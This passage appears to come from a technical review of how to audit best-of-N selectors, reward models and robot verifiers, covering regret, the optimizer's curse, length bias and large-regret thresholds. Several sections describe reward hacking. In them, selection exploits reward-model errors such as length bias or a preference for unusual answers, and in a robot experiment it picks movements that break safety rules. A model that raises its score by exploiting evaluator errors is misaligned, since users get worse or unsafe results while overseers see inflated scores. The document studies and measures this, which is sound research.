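The size of the opportunity is far less certain than the harm. When the researchers picked the candidate with the best record over both runs and scored it on those same runs, it beat random choice by 7.1 points. When they cross-fitted, picking on one run and scoring on the other, the gain was only 1.40 points, with an interval from −0.25 to 3.40 when they resampled episodes. In 20 states, one candidate succeeded twice while another failed twice, but shuffling the candidates' labels within each run would produce about 15 such states by chance. The data also failed a test of agreement between the two runs that the researchers had set in advance, and they call the evidence for a real opportunity weak and inconclusive.

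Regret is uncertain because the opportunity is uncertain. By the identity, the value selector's regret is 3.1 points if the opportunity was 1.40 and 8.8 points if it was 7.1. Comparing the selector with random choice requires only the chosen candidate's score and the pool's average, so an auditor can show that the selector did worse than random choice without knowing which candidate was best.

On either estimate, the value selector's regret is smaller than the best grasp verifier's, which was about 16 points. Yet the grasp verifier raised success by more than 21 points, while the value selector lowered it. An auditor who compared the two by regret alone would prefer the value selector, because even a poor choice from its candidate pools could lose little.

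The candidates differed in every state, and they differed more in the states with uniform outcomes than in the rest, so near-identical movements do not fully explain why the outcomes varied so little. The value estimates within a pool hardly differed, with a typical spread of about 0.0003.

Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, offer an explanation for the weak estimates. They retrained the value estimate of Cosmos Policy on 1,200 of the policy's own runs. The retrained estimate separated promising situations from unpromising ones with an AUROC of up to 0.90, but its ranking of candidates within one situation was still almost unrelated to their outcomes. Situations differ far more than the movements available in any one of them, so the network mostly learns to judge situations. This doesn't help a selector, because all its candidates start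 from the same situation.

Liu and colleagues also found a graphics bug in the simulator that could corrupt the robot's camera images without any error message. In one compute-heavy planning setup, it affected up to 65% of episodes. They ran the selection audit on data they had checked for the bug. Without that check, researchers could blame the selector for poor results caused by corrupted images.

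Their result is also narrow, since each test changed one decision and then let the base policy control the robot. A deployed selector would choose repeatedly. *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) tested repeated selection among eight candidates on all 24 tasks in the same simulator. The base policy succeeded 66.6% of the time and the value selector 67.4%, while a third method, which ranks candidates by how consistent the action is with its predicted result, reached 68.0%. These small gains don't contradict the audit, which covered only four tasks. Selecting by value seems to change very little on this model, and whether it helps or hurts may depend on the task.

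### Random, default or best in hindsight

The identity works for any baseline in the pool. Replacing the average score with the baseline's score gives

gain over the baseline = baseline's regret − evaluator's regret.

An evaluator does harm when its regret is higher than the baseline's on the same pools. The same evaluator can therefore be harmful compared with a stronger baseline but not with a weaker one.

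A random candidate is the natural baseline for best-of-N with a language model, because a user without the evaluator would have received one of the draws. But many robot policies have a default action, and the pool may contain many alternatives that the robot would never have taken without the evaluator.

Gao and colleagues created such pools on purpose. The movements that Cosmos Policy samples usually end within a few millimetres of each other, so there is little to choose between. The researchers therefore shifted the policy's own movement by 2 to 10 centimetres along each of the robot's axes. This gave selection room to improve on the default movement, which a held-out reference beat by 11 points on the test set of their benchmark. It also filled the pool with poor options. At the largest shift, the average altered movement was 7 to 14 points worse than the default.

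On that test set, random selection and selection by value both scored 8 to 10 points below the default, which is what the robot would have done without selection. This is a large loss, but a team that compared the value selector only with random selection would have found no noticeable harm. Adding candidates to a pool can lower the random baseline while it increases the opportunity for improvement, so a team that reports only the gain over random selection may credit its evaluator with avoiding bad options that the team itself added.

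A fixed rule can be a strong baseline when each option means the same thing every time. In four other robot tasks, Hong and colleagues gave the robot eight scripted options per scene, such as holding an object at a particular point. Their fixed rule ranks the options by how often they succeeded in the 16 labelled scenes, then always takes the highest-ranked workable one. It uses no other information about the scene. The table gives its success rate beside those of the two neural verifiers.

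| Task | Fixed rule | Direct training | Read-to-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a can in a basket | 74.1% | 69.8% | 73.8% |
| Hand over a block | 95.3% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| Stamp a seal | 66.7% | 64.3% | 65.6% |
| Adjust a bottle | 61.8% | 58.1% | 63.0% |

The directly trained verifier lost to the fixed rule on three of the four tasks, and even the better-trained one beat it on only two. In the moving-bottle task, the planner works out new grasps for every scene, so no option carries over from one scene to the next. The researchers instead wrote a rule that chooses the grasp whose planned arrival time is closest to the bottle's. This rule succeeded in 71.0% of the 512 scenes, ahead of the better neural verifier (69.4%) but behind the better tree verifier (75.5%). Simple rules like these take little effort to test, and a team that skips them could deploy a verifier that does worse than a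 simple rule would.

The most demanding baseline is the best single option in hindsight, known in algorithm selection as the "single best solver". The learned selectors in *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* lost to this baseline, even though a perfect chooser would have been 9.7 points more accurate than the best single model, averaged over 16 versions of the dropout task.

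Viola finds the same pattern in machine translation, where automatic metrics chose a system for each type of text. Their choices were worse than using the best single system for every type of text in 587 of 702 comparisons, and better in 86. Robot simulators can fail in this way too. One version of the SIMPLER simulator, choosing among six policies for each of four tasks, lost 19.7 points on average, compared with 9.7 for the best single policy.

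### Reward models against a fixed sample number

Viola also applies the hindsight baseline to best-of-32, using data from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a public test of reward models. PPE contains 32 sampled answers to each question from five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science, coding and other skills. Viola tested 14 scorers, including a simple baseline based on length, on 489 to 510 questions per benchmark, which gave 70 comparisons. Each comparison was between a scorer and a rule such as "always return answer number 17", with the number chosen after seeing which one did best on that benchmark. The scorer did worse than the rule in 30 of the 70 comparisons.

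This result is less damning than it sounds, because the hindsight rule has an advantage that no real system could have. Answer 17 to one question has nothing in common with answer 17 to another, so always picking the same number amounts to picking at random. With about 500 questions, the success rates of the 32 numbers vary by chance around their average, with a standard deviation of up to 2.2 percentage points. The highest of the 32 tends to be about two standard deviations above the average, so the hindsight rule could beat random choice by as much as 4.5 points by luck alone.

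A reward model that improved on random choice by two points could easily be among the 30. This does not show that those models did harm in the ordinary sense, only that any benefit was too small to beat a lucky result, which is still disappointing after generating and scoring 32 answers.

The hindsight baseline is less artificial for the translation systems and robot policies, because the same options are available from task to task. A developer could find a good system on past tasks and use it on new ones. The baseline still benefits from some luck because the winner is picked and scored on the same tasks, especially when there are many options and few tasks. It is fairer to choose the fixed option on one set of decisions and compare it with the evaluator on another, as Hong and colleagues did with their fixed rule.

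### Keeping the default unless there is reason to leave it

Gao and colleagues used their measurements to build a selector that beats the default. They found that nearly all the room for improvement was in situations where the robot's default movement would fail, so their selector first uses a classifier to predict whether it will. If the classifier predicts failure, a second model ranks twelve shifted movements and picks one. Otherwise, the robot executes the default. They trained both models on the outcomes of executed alternatives instead of relying on the policy's value estimate.

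A further test of the design used 400 new starting states from LIBERO-Plus, another robot simulation benchmark. The classifier predicted failure at 45% of decision points. Taking a random shift at those points lowered success by 1.9 points compared with always keeping the default. Using the one direction that had worked best in training changed success by 0.1 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The trained ranker raised it by 2.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 3.4. These comparisons rule out the explanations that any change helps when the robot is about to fail and that the policy just needed a constant correction.

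Over whole tasks, the selector raised success from 76.9% to 81.6%. The gain was largest when the robot started from an unusual position, where the default failed most often. Success in those cases rose from 65.1% to 75.8%. On tasks that were not in the selector's training data, success rose from 62.6% to 69.8%.

Even a selector that helps on average does harm in some cases. The researchers ran each episode on the unseen tasks three times with the selector and three times without it. In 62 episodes, the robot failed every time without the selector and succeeded every time with it. In 26 episodes, the reverse happened.

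Helpful selection also appears outside robotics. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) had models judge whether statements about a video were true, then used chosen verifiers to rerank another model's answers. They compared choosing a verifier by testing candidates on false statements that denied an event had happened with choosing one by testing them on false statements that kept the event but changed a detail. The answering model mostly made the second kind of mistake. Both chosen verifiers improved its accuracy, but the one picked with the denials raised it only about half as much, so an evaluator can be better than no selection and still be the wrong one to deploy.

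Selection that takes extra time has to beat the baseline to be worthwhile. In a small test by Hong and colleagues, a robot repeatedly chose among candidate movements in the PushT block-pushing task. The base policy succeeded in 42 of 100 episodes, with an average episode time of 23.5 seconds. With eight candidates per decision, the robot succeeded in 40, and the average episode took 188 seconds. With sixteen, it succeeded in 51, but an episode took almost six minutes, and the improvement could still be due to chance after correction for the four pool sizes tested.

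## Chance error and systematic misselection

Positive regret doesn't show why the evaluator passed over a better candidate. One noisy score may have favoured the wrong answer by chance, or the evaluator may rate long answers too highly and repeat the mistake on the next prompt. The remedy depends on the cause, because averaging several scores reduces random noise but not a bias towards long answers.

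To compare the two causes, write a candidate's learned score as its reference score plus an error:

s(c) = r(c) + e(c).

If the evaluator uses a different scale, the auditor converts its scores first. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change which candidates the evaluator chooses.

The chosen candidate's learned score is at least as high as that of the best available candidate. Substituting the formula for both scores and rearranging gives

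regret ≤ e(chosen) − e(best available).

A regret of 0.20 requires the evaluator to overrate the chosen candidate by at least 0.20 more than it overrates the best one. An error that all the candidates share cancels out of this difference. For example, a judge that gives every answer to a hard question 20 points too many still picks the same answer.

### The optimizer's curse

An evaluator tends to overrate its pick even when its errors average zero for every candidate. Smith and Winkler showed this in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) for decision analysts who rank projects by estimated value. Suppose three answers are equally good and each score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The winner is the answer with the luckiest error, and its score is on average 0.85 too high. With 30 equally good answers, the average is about 2 too high.

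Regret in this example is zero because all the options are equally good, so overrating and regret are different quantities. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which deals with randomised experiments, links them with an identity. The top estimate's excess over the chosen option's true value equals the regret plus that estimate's excess over the best option's true value.

The table uses figures from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, which had understated the overestimates (0.22 instead of 0.54 in the second row). The three options have evenly spaced true values, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The limits in the last column follow from the other columns. A wrong pick loses at least one gap between adjacent true values, which sets the lower limit. The upper limit is the overestimate, because e(best available) averages zero.

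| Gap between neighbouring values | Average overestimate of the pick | Correct picks | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% | 0.16 to 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% | about 0.06 |

The easiest way to check an evaluator is to compare the learned and reference scores of the candidates it chose, since this takes only one reference score per decision. An auditor who did this would find overrating in every row, and the most in the row where regret is zero.

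### How much regret chance error can cause

The bound that Jia and colleagues use for planners, 2σ√(2 ln N), follows from the inequality above in four steps.

1. The chosen candidate's error is at most the largest error in the pool, and −e(best available) is at most the largest of the errors with their signs reversed. Average regret is therefore at most the sum of the averages of these two maxima.
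2. If the errors average zero and have tails no heavier than a bell curve with spread σ, the average of exp(t·e) is at most exp(t²σ²/2) for every positive t.
3. The exponential of t times the largest error is one of N such terms, so it can't exceed their sum, which averages at most N·exp(t²σ²/2). Because the exponential function curves upwards, exp(t × the average largest error) obeys the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the average largest error is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.
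4. This limit is lowest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The same holds with the signs reversed, and adding the two gives 2σ√(2 ln N).

The factor of two in the bound is unnecessary for a fixed pool, because the error of the best available candidate averages zero. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) uses the smaller bound to calculate an upper limit on how much a search process overrates the candidates it keeps. With 10 to about 30 candidates, each measured once with noise of 0.023, the limit is 0.05 to 0.06. Measuring each candidate four times halves this limit.

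The bound grows slowly, rising by 41% when the pool goes from 16 candidates to 256. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) takes a more exact result from animal breeding, which applies if the true qualities also follow a bell curve. The winner's real lead over the pool average is then its apparent lead multiplied by the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. If half the variation is noise, a pick that seems 10 points better than average is really about 5 points better.

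Under these conditions, the value of the best candidate, the value of the chosen candidate and the regret all rise with N, while recovery stays the same (71% when half the variation is noise). Because noise alone can make regret rise, rising regret is not evidence of systematic misselection.

### An error that follows length

An error that depends on a feature of the candidate doesn't cancel when candidates are compared, because candidates in the same pool differ in that feature. When candidates carry different biases, "the winner is also selected on bias" (*Decision System Engineering*, 2026).

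Suppose a model writes eight answers to one question, and the evaluator's score is the reference score plus 0.05 for every 100 words.

| Answer | Words | Reference score | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 800 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

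If the system samples only the first N of these answers, it chooses as follows.

| N | Words in chosen answer | Its learned score | Its reference score | Best available | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 800 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The chosen answers get longer but do not improve, while the learned score rises steadily. At N = 8, the evaluator does exactly as well as random choice. Without the length bonus, it would have picked answer 5, which has zero regret.

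A length bias doesn't always stall quality. It does here because quality reaches its limit at 0.80 while length keeps growing. If quality and length were independent and normally distributed, the bias would affect regret exactly as random noise of the same size would, so an auditor who looked only at regret could not tell the bias from noise. The chosen answers would become both longer and better as N grew.

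Real reward models tend to give longer answers higher scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the tendency to training data in which the answers people preferred are disproportionately long. Some of the preference for longer answers may be justified. The same paper cites two corrections for length that weakened the correlation but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

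*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how the tendency affects best-of-N selection. They edited the last layer of a reward model to weaken its dependence on features such as length and confident tone. The original and edited versions then chose from the same pools of answers, so any difference came from the scoring. A separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, rated answer quality from 1 to 10.

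With answers from the language model Qwen3-4B, the original reward model's picks grew from 246 words at N = 16 to 265 at N = 256, and their quality rose from 4.84 to 4.96. With Llama-3.2-3B, length hardly changed (263 to 267 words) and quality rose from 4.16 to 4.43. Length grows much more steeply in the worked example than in these pools. The edited version of the reward model gives stronger evidence of bias. In all six comparisons, its picks were 10% to 17% shorter than the original's and slightly higher in quality, so the extra words had brought no benefit that the judge could detect.

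### Comparing regret with shuffled errors

An auditor who can't edit the evaluator can test whether its errors are correlated with a feature such as answer length. The auditor takes the decisions with positive regret and averages how much longer the chosen answer was than the best available one. This average would rarely be exactly zero even if length had no effect, so the auditor needs something to compare it with.

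To test whether chance could explain the figure, the auditor shuffles the errors among the candidates within each pool, adds them back to the reference scores, picks the new winners and recalculates the figure. Repeating this a thousand times shows how the figure varies when the errors have the same sizes but no connection with length. If the real figure is larger than 99% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. Shuffling the errors rather than the lengths preserves any real tendency for longer answers to be better.

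In the worked example, the largest error falls on the longest answer. Randomly shuffling the errors would produce this match one time in eight, so one pool can't show that the error is systematic. The same match in all of ten pools of eight answers would happen by chance about once in a billion.

If the reference only marks answers right or wrong, the errors have no natural scale. The auditor can instead shuffle the learned scores separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones, then compare the lengths of the answers selected before and after the shuffle.

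The test's main weakness is that it covers only the features someone thought to measure. It can also identify the wrong feature. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality. An apparent length bias might be a preference for headings and lists, and correcting for length alone could shift the bias to another feature. An auditor who tests fifty features should also expect two or three to look significant at the 5% level by chance, and so needs a stricter threshold.

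Before running a feature test to find the cause of regret, the auditor should check that the apparent regret is not just chance error. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) did this for software that writes many prompts and keeps the one with the best validation score. In one run, the best prompt seemed to beat the final choice by 6.8 points, but random variation alone could produce an apparent gap of 6 to 12 points. Across 12 runs, the corrected estimate of regret was −0.1 points, and the interval excluded values above 1.1.

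### Over-optimisation as N grows

A second test is to repeat the selection with pools of different sizes. The auditor can draw the smaller pools from a large one, so this needs no new candidates. Regret rises with pool size whether the errors are random or systematic, so the reference score of the chosen candidate is more useful. With bell-curve noise, this score keeps rising as the pool grows. If it peaks and then falls, the evaluator is making large errors on candidates that appear only in big pools. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the system raises its score by exploiting the evaluator's mistakes.

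Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, cite a 2021 example of this pattern with a verifier for maths solutions. Most later work builds on a 2022 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. As they used an imperfect reward model to choose among more answers, true quality first improved and then dropped, while the reward model's score kept rising.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives a recent example with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Noise unrelated to quality can't make selection worse than random choice on average, so it could explain the fall to 1.7% only if a randomly chosen answer was almost never right.

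The researchers suspected that the reward model overrates unusual answers. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted its prediction error from the score. This raised the final accuracy on GSM8K to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy was 22.1% when they chose the most typical answer and ignored the reward. The result suggests that the errors followed a feature after all, though being unusual to this network is much harder to spot than length.

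Chance error can also produce a peak followed by a fall, so this pattern doesn't prove systematic misselection. If a few random errors are far larger than any real difference in quality, a large pool usually contains one, and selection drifts back towards random choice. A biased evaluator, in turn, may show no fall because the largest pool was too small, or because the bias behaves like the bell-curve length error described above.

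### How fast regret can grow

Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound on their version of regret, the distance to a comparator that need not be in the pool. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

regret ≲ C/N + √(N·ε²).

C measures how rarely the model writes what the comparator would write. If the comparator always gives one particular answer, and the model writes that answer one time in 50, C is 50. The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as the comparator's.

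The second term accounts for the reward model's errors, where ε² is its average squared error on the generating model's ordinary answers. Best-of-N returns any given answer at most N times as often as the generating model writes it, so the average squared error on returned answers is at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

Suppose a reward model scores answers correctly except for one in a thousand, which it overrates so much that such an answer always beats the correctly scored ones. A single draw returns an overrated answer 0.1% of the time, best-of-16 returns one 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time.

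Going from 16 candidates to 256 quadruples this second term but raises the bell-curve bound by only 41%. The bell-curve condition limits the chance of a large error on every candidate, while a low average squared error still allows very large errors on rare ones.

Huang and colleagues also prove that regret can grow almost this fast. With the best N, which balances the two terms, regret is proportional to ε^(2/3) in the worst case. They give another algorithm whose regret is proportional to ε, the best possible rate. If ε is 0.001 and constants are ignored, this lowers worst-case regret from 0.01 to 0.001. The algorithm picks at random among answers above a threshold, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows.

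Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that best-of-N is nearly optimal under assumptions closer to practice. The two papers, which share Block as an author, differ in what they measure.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | High average true reward | High win rate against ordinary answers from the model |
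| Reward-model error | Average squared error | Share of answer pairs in the wrong order |
| Gap between model and comparator | How much likelier the comparator's answers are under the comparator, on average | How much of the comparator's probability exceeds M times the model's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
| Best-of-N with N too large | Gets worse | Gets worse |

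Sriraman and Block argue that people usually train reward models on comparisons between answers, so the data contain only a ranking, not true numerical rewards. Best-of-N also uses only the ranking, so doubling every score leaves its choice unchanged, even though it changes the squared error.

The disagreement arises from rare answers. Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N falls short by constructing cases where a small set of improbable answers has very high rewards. Missing these answers lowers the average reward but hardly affects the win rate, since beating an ordinary answer by a lot counts the same as beating it by a little. Sriraman and Block also show that a low rate of ordering errors doesn't guarantee a high average reward.

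The two results are compatible. When answers are either right or wrong, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and both papers find that best-of-N is near-optimal with the right N. For chat answers that people compare in pairs, win rate seems the more natural goal. An audit that measures regret in dollars or harm to patients is closer to the first setting, because there the size of a rare mistake matters.

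The two papers agree that performance declines when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose choosing at random among the answers in a fixed top fraction by score, which prevents the decline. Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, first discard answers that appear rarely in the sample, then take the one with the highest reward among the rest. Their guarantee assumes one correct answer, as in many maths problems. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, study a softer rule that sometimes returns a lower-scoring answer, and find that it helps most when the reward model is poor.

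### Reward hacking in a robot

A November 2026 experiment by Khattar and colleagues shows how different errors can produce similar symptoms. A robot policy proposes up to 75 short movements, and a simulator predicts the result of each and scores it for progress and safety. The researchers added known errors only to this simulator, so they could rescore every choice with the correct version. One error was random noise in the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The other two were systematic errors, in which the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands.

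They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times for each setting. The tasks had safety rules, such as not touching a person's hand. The table pools all three types of error.

| Verifier | Candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, the faulty verifiers still helped a little. The reversals occurred in particular tasks, and the paper selects the tasks that show them most clearly. In one group of tasks near a person, with an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In one task with position noise, completion fell from 50% to 10%, but this was a drop from only five completed episodes to one. Picking the worst cases after seeing the results exaggerates such falls, as in the optimizer's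 curse.

The evidence on individual decisions is stronger. The researchers counted how often the system chose a movement that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a rule in the correct simulator. They replayed the same saved decisions with 5 and then 75 candidates, under a rule that allowed only movements predicted to be safe. The count rose from 95 to 161 with position noise, and from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42 with the two faulty arms.

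Random and systematic errors both made the counts rise, so an auditor who saw only the counts could not tell which fault the simulator had. Averaging several simulator runs per movement would probably reduce the position noise, but it would not correct an arm that responds too strongly in every run.

At N = 75, the softer selection rule raised safe completion by about four points with either faulty arm and by about one point with position noise. The best amount of softening differed between the errors, so a developer would need to know something about the fault before choosing how much to soften the rule.

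### Averaging over several evaluators

An auditor can test whether chance differences between training runs cause some of the regret by training several evaluators separately and averaging their scores. Errors particular to one evaluator tend to cancel, shrinking by a factor of √M with M evaluators, while errors they all share remain. A clear drop in regret shows that these differences caused some of it.

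The regret that remains after averaging is harder to interpret, because the evaluators may share a bias towards length, lack the same information, or have learned from the same mislabelled examples. Averaging can't separate these causes, and it underestimates the effect of chance when the evaluators aren't independent.

Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues used this idea in a method called Decision-Aligned Selection (*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, 2026). They studied the same kind of goal-image planner as Jia and colleagues. At each state they froze the planner's final candidates, drew 128 of them and executed each in a simulator. All the world models then chose from the same pools, so differences in the results came only from their choices.

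The experiment covered six pairings of a released world model with a task. Continuing training on each pairing with three recipes produced 18 configurations. On the development pools, prediction error fell in all 18, by up to 23%. Selection improved significantly in only seven.

Training reduced prediction error by 23% in two configurations but affected their choices differently. On PushT, the block-pushing task, it closed 50% of the gap between the original model's choices and those it would have made with the real outcomes. On Cube, in which a robot arm moves a cube, training changed 80% of the choices, but 13% got better, 16% got worse and the rest were ties.

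The researchers split the regret of each choice into two parts:

regret = selection part + objective part.

The selection part is the loss from using predicted outcomes instead of real ones. The objective part is the loss that would remain with real outcomes, because the plan closest to the goal in the model's internal representation may not be the best one physically. The selection part can be negative when a prediction error happens to lead to a better plan. Before the extra training, faulty predictions caused wrong picks in 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, and a faulty objective caused them in at most 20%.

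Much of the prediction error was common to all the candidates. Between 35% and 83% of the variation in the cost error came from a constant added to every candidate in a given state, which doesn't affect which one is chosen. Training can remove a lot of this error without improving any decisions, as seems to have happened on Cube. But a shared error in the predicted outcome has the same effect as moving the goal, and it can reorder the plans if the shift is large compared with their distance from the goal.

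To isolate the errors that matter, the researchers rescale the predicted costs to fit the real ones as closely as possible, using one positive multiplier and one constant per state. They call the largest remaining error the decision-relevant residual, or DRR, and prove that

real cost of the chosen plan − lowest real cost ≤ 2 × DRR.

The reasoning is much the same as for the first inequality in this section. At worst, the model makes the chosen plan look one DRR better and the best plan one DRR worse. The model must therefore choose the best plan if it leads the runner-up by more than twice the DRR. The bound applies to costs in the model's internal representation, so it doesn't limit the physical regret, which also includes the objective part.

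Reductions in the DRR on the development pools predicted improvements in selection on separate test pools better than reductions in squared prediction error did. Across the 18 configurations, the rank correlations were 0.82 for the DRR and 0.61 for squared prediction error. For the two configurations with equal gains in prediction, the DRR fell by 19% on PushT and 3% on Cube. On the test pools, training closed 57% of the gap for PushT and 8% for Cube.

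Decision-Aligned Selection averages the standardised costs from three separately trained copies of a model and adds a penalty where they disagree. This combined score chose better than a single copy in 12 of the 18 configurations, with a median gain of 1.6 points of the gap. Averaging without the penalty chose better than a single copy in 16, with a median gain of 2.2 points. Training one model three times as long made selection worse in most configurations.

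Averaging the copies produced only small gains because their errors were mostly the same. The copies had started from the same released model and differed only in their random seeds, and at most 28% of their error was independent. On PushT with one of the two model families, only 1% was independent, and averaging gained almost nothing. Combining copies from different training recipes raised both the independent share and the gain in all six pairings, though none of the six improvements was significant on its own.

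The method also helped somewhat when the planner controlled a whole task. On PushT with the other model family, success rose from 89.6% with one copy to 92.0% with three. A single copy that considered three times as many candidates reached 89.3%, so the improvement didn't come from the extra computation. Over nine prespecified comparisons, the average gain was only half a point. Planning with three copies also takes about three times as long. On one navigation task, each call took 74 seconds instead of 24.

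## The fraction of decisions with large regret

Mean regret doesn't show how unevenly losses are spread across decisions. Suppose two evaluators each make 100 decisions, with reference scores from 0 to 1. The first has a regret of 0.05 on every decision. The second picks the best candidate 95 times and has a regret of 1.0, the maximum, on the remaining five decisions. Both have a mean regret of 0.05. If the candidates are drafts of an email, a user may not care which evaluator makes the choice. If they are drug doses, few hospitals would accept the second evaluator, because it picked the worst possible dose five times.

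The large-regret fraction tells the two apart. The auditor states a threshold t and calculates

large-regret fraction = decisions with regret above t ÷ all decisions.

| | Steady evaluator | Erratic evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Mean regret | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fraction above 0.01 | 100% | 5% |
| Fraction above 0.2 | 0% | 5% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of decisions | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Maximum regret | 0.05 | 1.0 |

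The mean does set an upper limit on the fraction. Each decision above the threshold adds more than t to the total regret, and the others add at least zero because regret is never negative. The total is therefore at least t times the number of decisions above the threshold. Dividing by t and by the number of decisions gives

large-regret fraction ≤ mean regret ÷ t.

This limit is Markov's inequality. With a mean regret of 0.05 and a threshold of 0.2, up to 25% of decisions could have large regret, so we learn little about either evaluator from the limit here. It is more useful when the mean is tiny. A mean of 0.001, for example, would allow at most 0.5%. The limit does not hold if an evaluator can return answers from outside the pool, because regret can then be negative.

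The fraction ignores how far a decision's regret exceeds the threshold, so a regret of 0.21 counts the same as a regret of 1.0. A tail average, such as the mean regret of the worst 5% of decisions, accounts for this. Maximum regret is simpler but depends heavily on the size of the audit, so maxima from audits of different sizes are not comparable. If one decision in a thousand has a regret of 1.0, an audit of 100 decisions has about a 10% chance of including one, while an audit of 10,000 will almost certainly include one.

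The chess site Lichess deals with the same problem when it grades a player's whole game. It scores each move from 0 to 100 by how much the move lowered the player's chances of winning. One terrible move in an even game would hardly affect an ordinary average of these scores, so half of the final grade comes from a harmonic mean, which gives low scores more influence. With nine moves at 100 and one at 10, the ordinary mean is 91 and the harmonic mean is 53. The site tuned the formula to match what players expect, so the result is harder to interpret than a count of bad moves.

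### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should mark a loss that matters to the people affected, and the units of the reference score may not show where that is. Chess engines measure positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Losing 300 centipawns in an even position is a serious error, but the same loss hardly matters when the player is already winning easily. Lichess therefore converts centipawns to a winning chance before it judges a move:

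winning chance (%) = 50 + 50 × (2 ÷ (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1).

By this formula, falling from 0 to −300 centipawns lowers the winning chance from 50% to 25%, while falling from +1,000 to +700 lowers it only from 97.5% to 92.9%. A threshold of 10 percentage points counts only the first loss as large. No threshold in centipawns could separate the two, because both are losses of 300 centipawns.

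*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) derives a similar conversion from games by grouping positions with nearly the same engine score and counting how often the player went on to win. An auditor could do the same with a judge's ratings from 1 to 10, for example by counting how often users had to redo the work at each rating. Backgammon analysis programs express the size of an error in equity, the average number of points a player stands to win, so in games played for money the units already match the stakes.

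Even a sensible cut-off is ambiguous if its scale is unclear. In a Lichess forum thread, *What Constitutes an Inaccuracy?*, a user quotes the site's code, which labels a fall in winning chances of 0.1 an inaccuracy, 0.2 a mistake and 0.3 a blunder. The user reads 0.3 as 30 percentage points. But the part of the formula inside the outer brackets runs from −1 to +1, and on that scale 0.3 is 15 points. A move that takes a player from +240 to +60 centipawns is a fall of 15.3 points, which is an inaccuracy on the user's reading but a blunder on the −1 to +1 scale. Cut-offs also differ between chess sites. *Chess Move Classifications Explained*, a guide from one of them, counts a fall of about 20 points or more as a blunder.

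Ranking and selection, a field of statistics, offers another way to set a threshold. According to *Review on Ranking and Selection* (2020), Bechhofer introduced the indifference zone in 1954, using a parameter δ for the smallest difference worth detecting. *Asymptotic Validity of the Bayes-Inspired Indifference Zone Procedure* (2015) explains that the usual guarantee, a high probability of picking the best option, applies only when that option leads the runner-up by at least δ.

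Later work covers those contests by counting any option within δ of the best as a good selection. *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best* (2019) states the guarantee as

probability that regret ≤ δ is at least 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user will tolerate. The large-regret fraction at threshold δ estimates the probability of the opposite event. *The (Surprising) Sample Optimality of Greedy Procedures for Large-Scale Ranking and Selection* (2023) recommends this goal especially for large sets of options, where finding the single best can be prohibitively hard but finding a good one is easier.

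The guarantee is stronger than a low fraction in an audit because it covers repeated noisy tests of the same options, whatever those options are. An audit counts errors across different decisions, so a fraction of 5% could mean that the evaluator nearly always fails on one kind of request that makes up 5% of the sample. An auditor who finds several large regrets should check what those decisions have in common.

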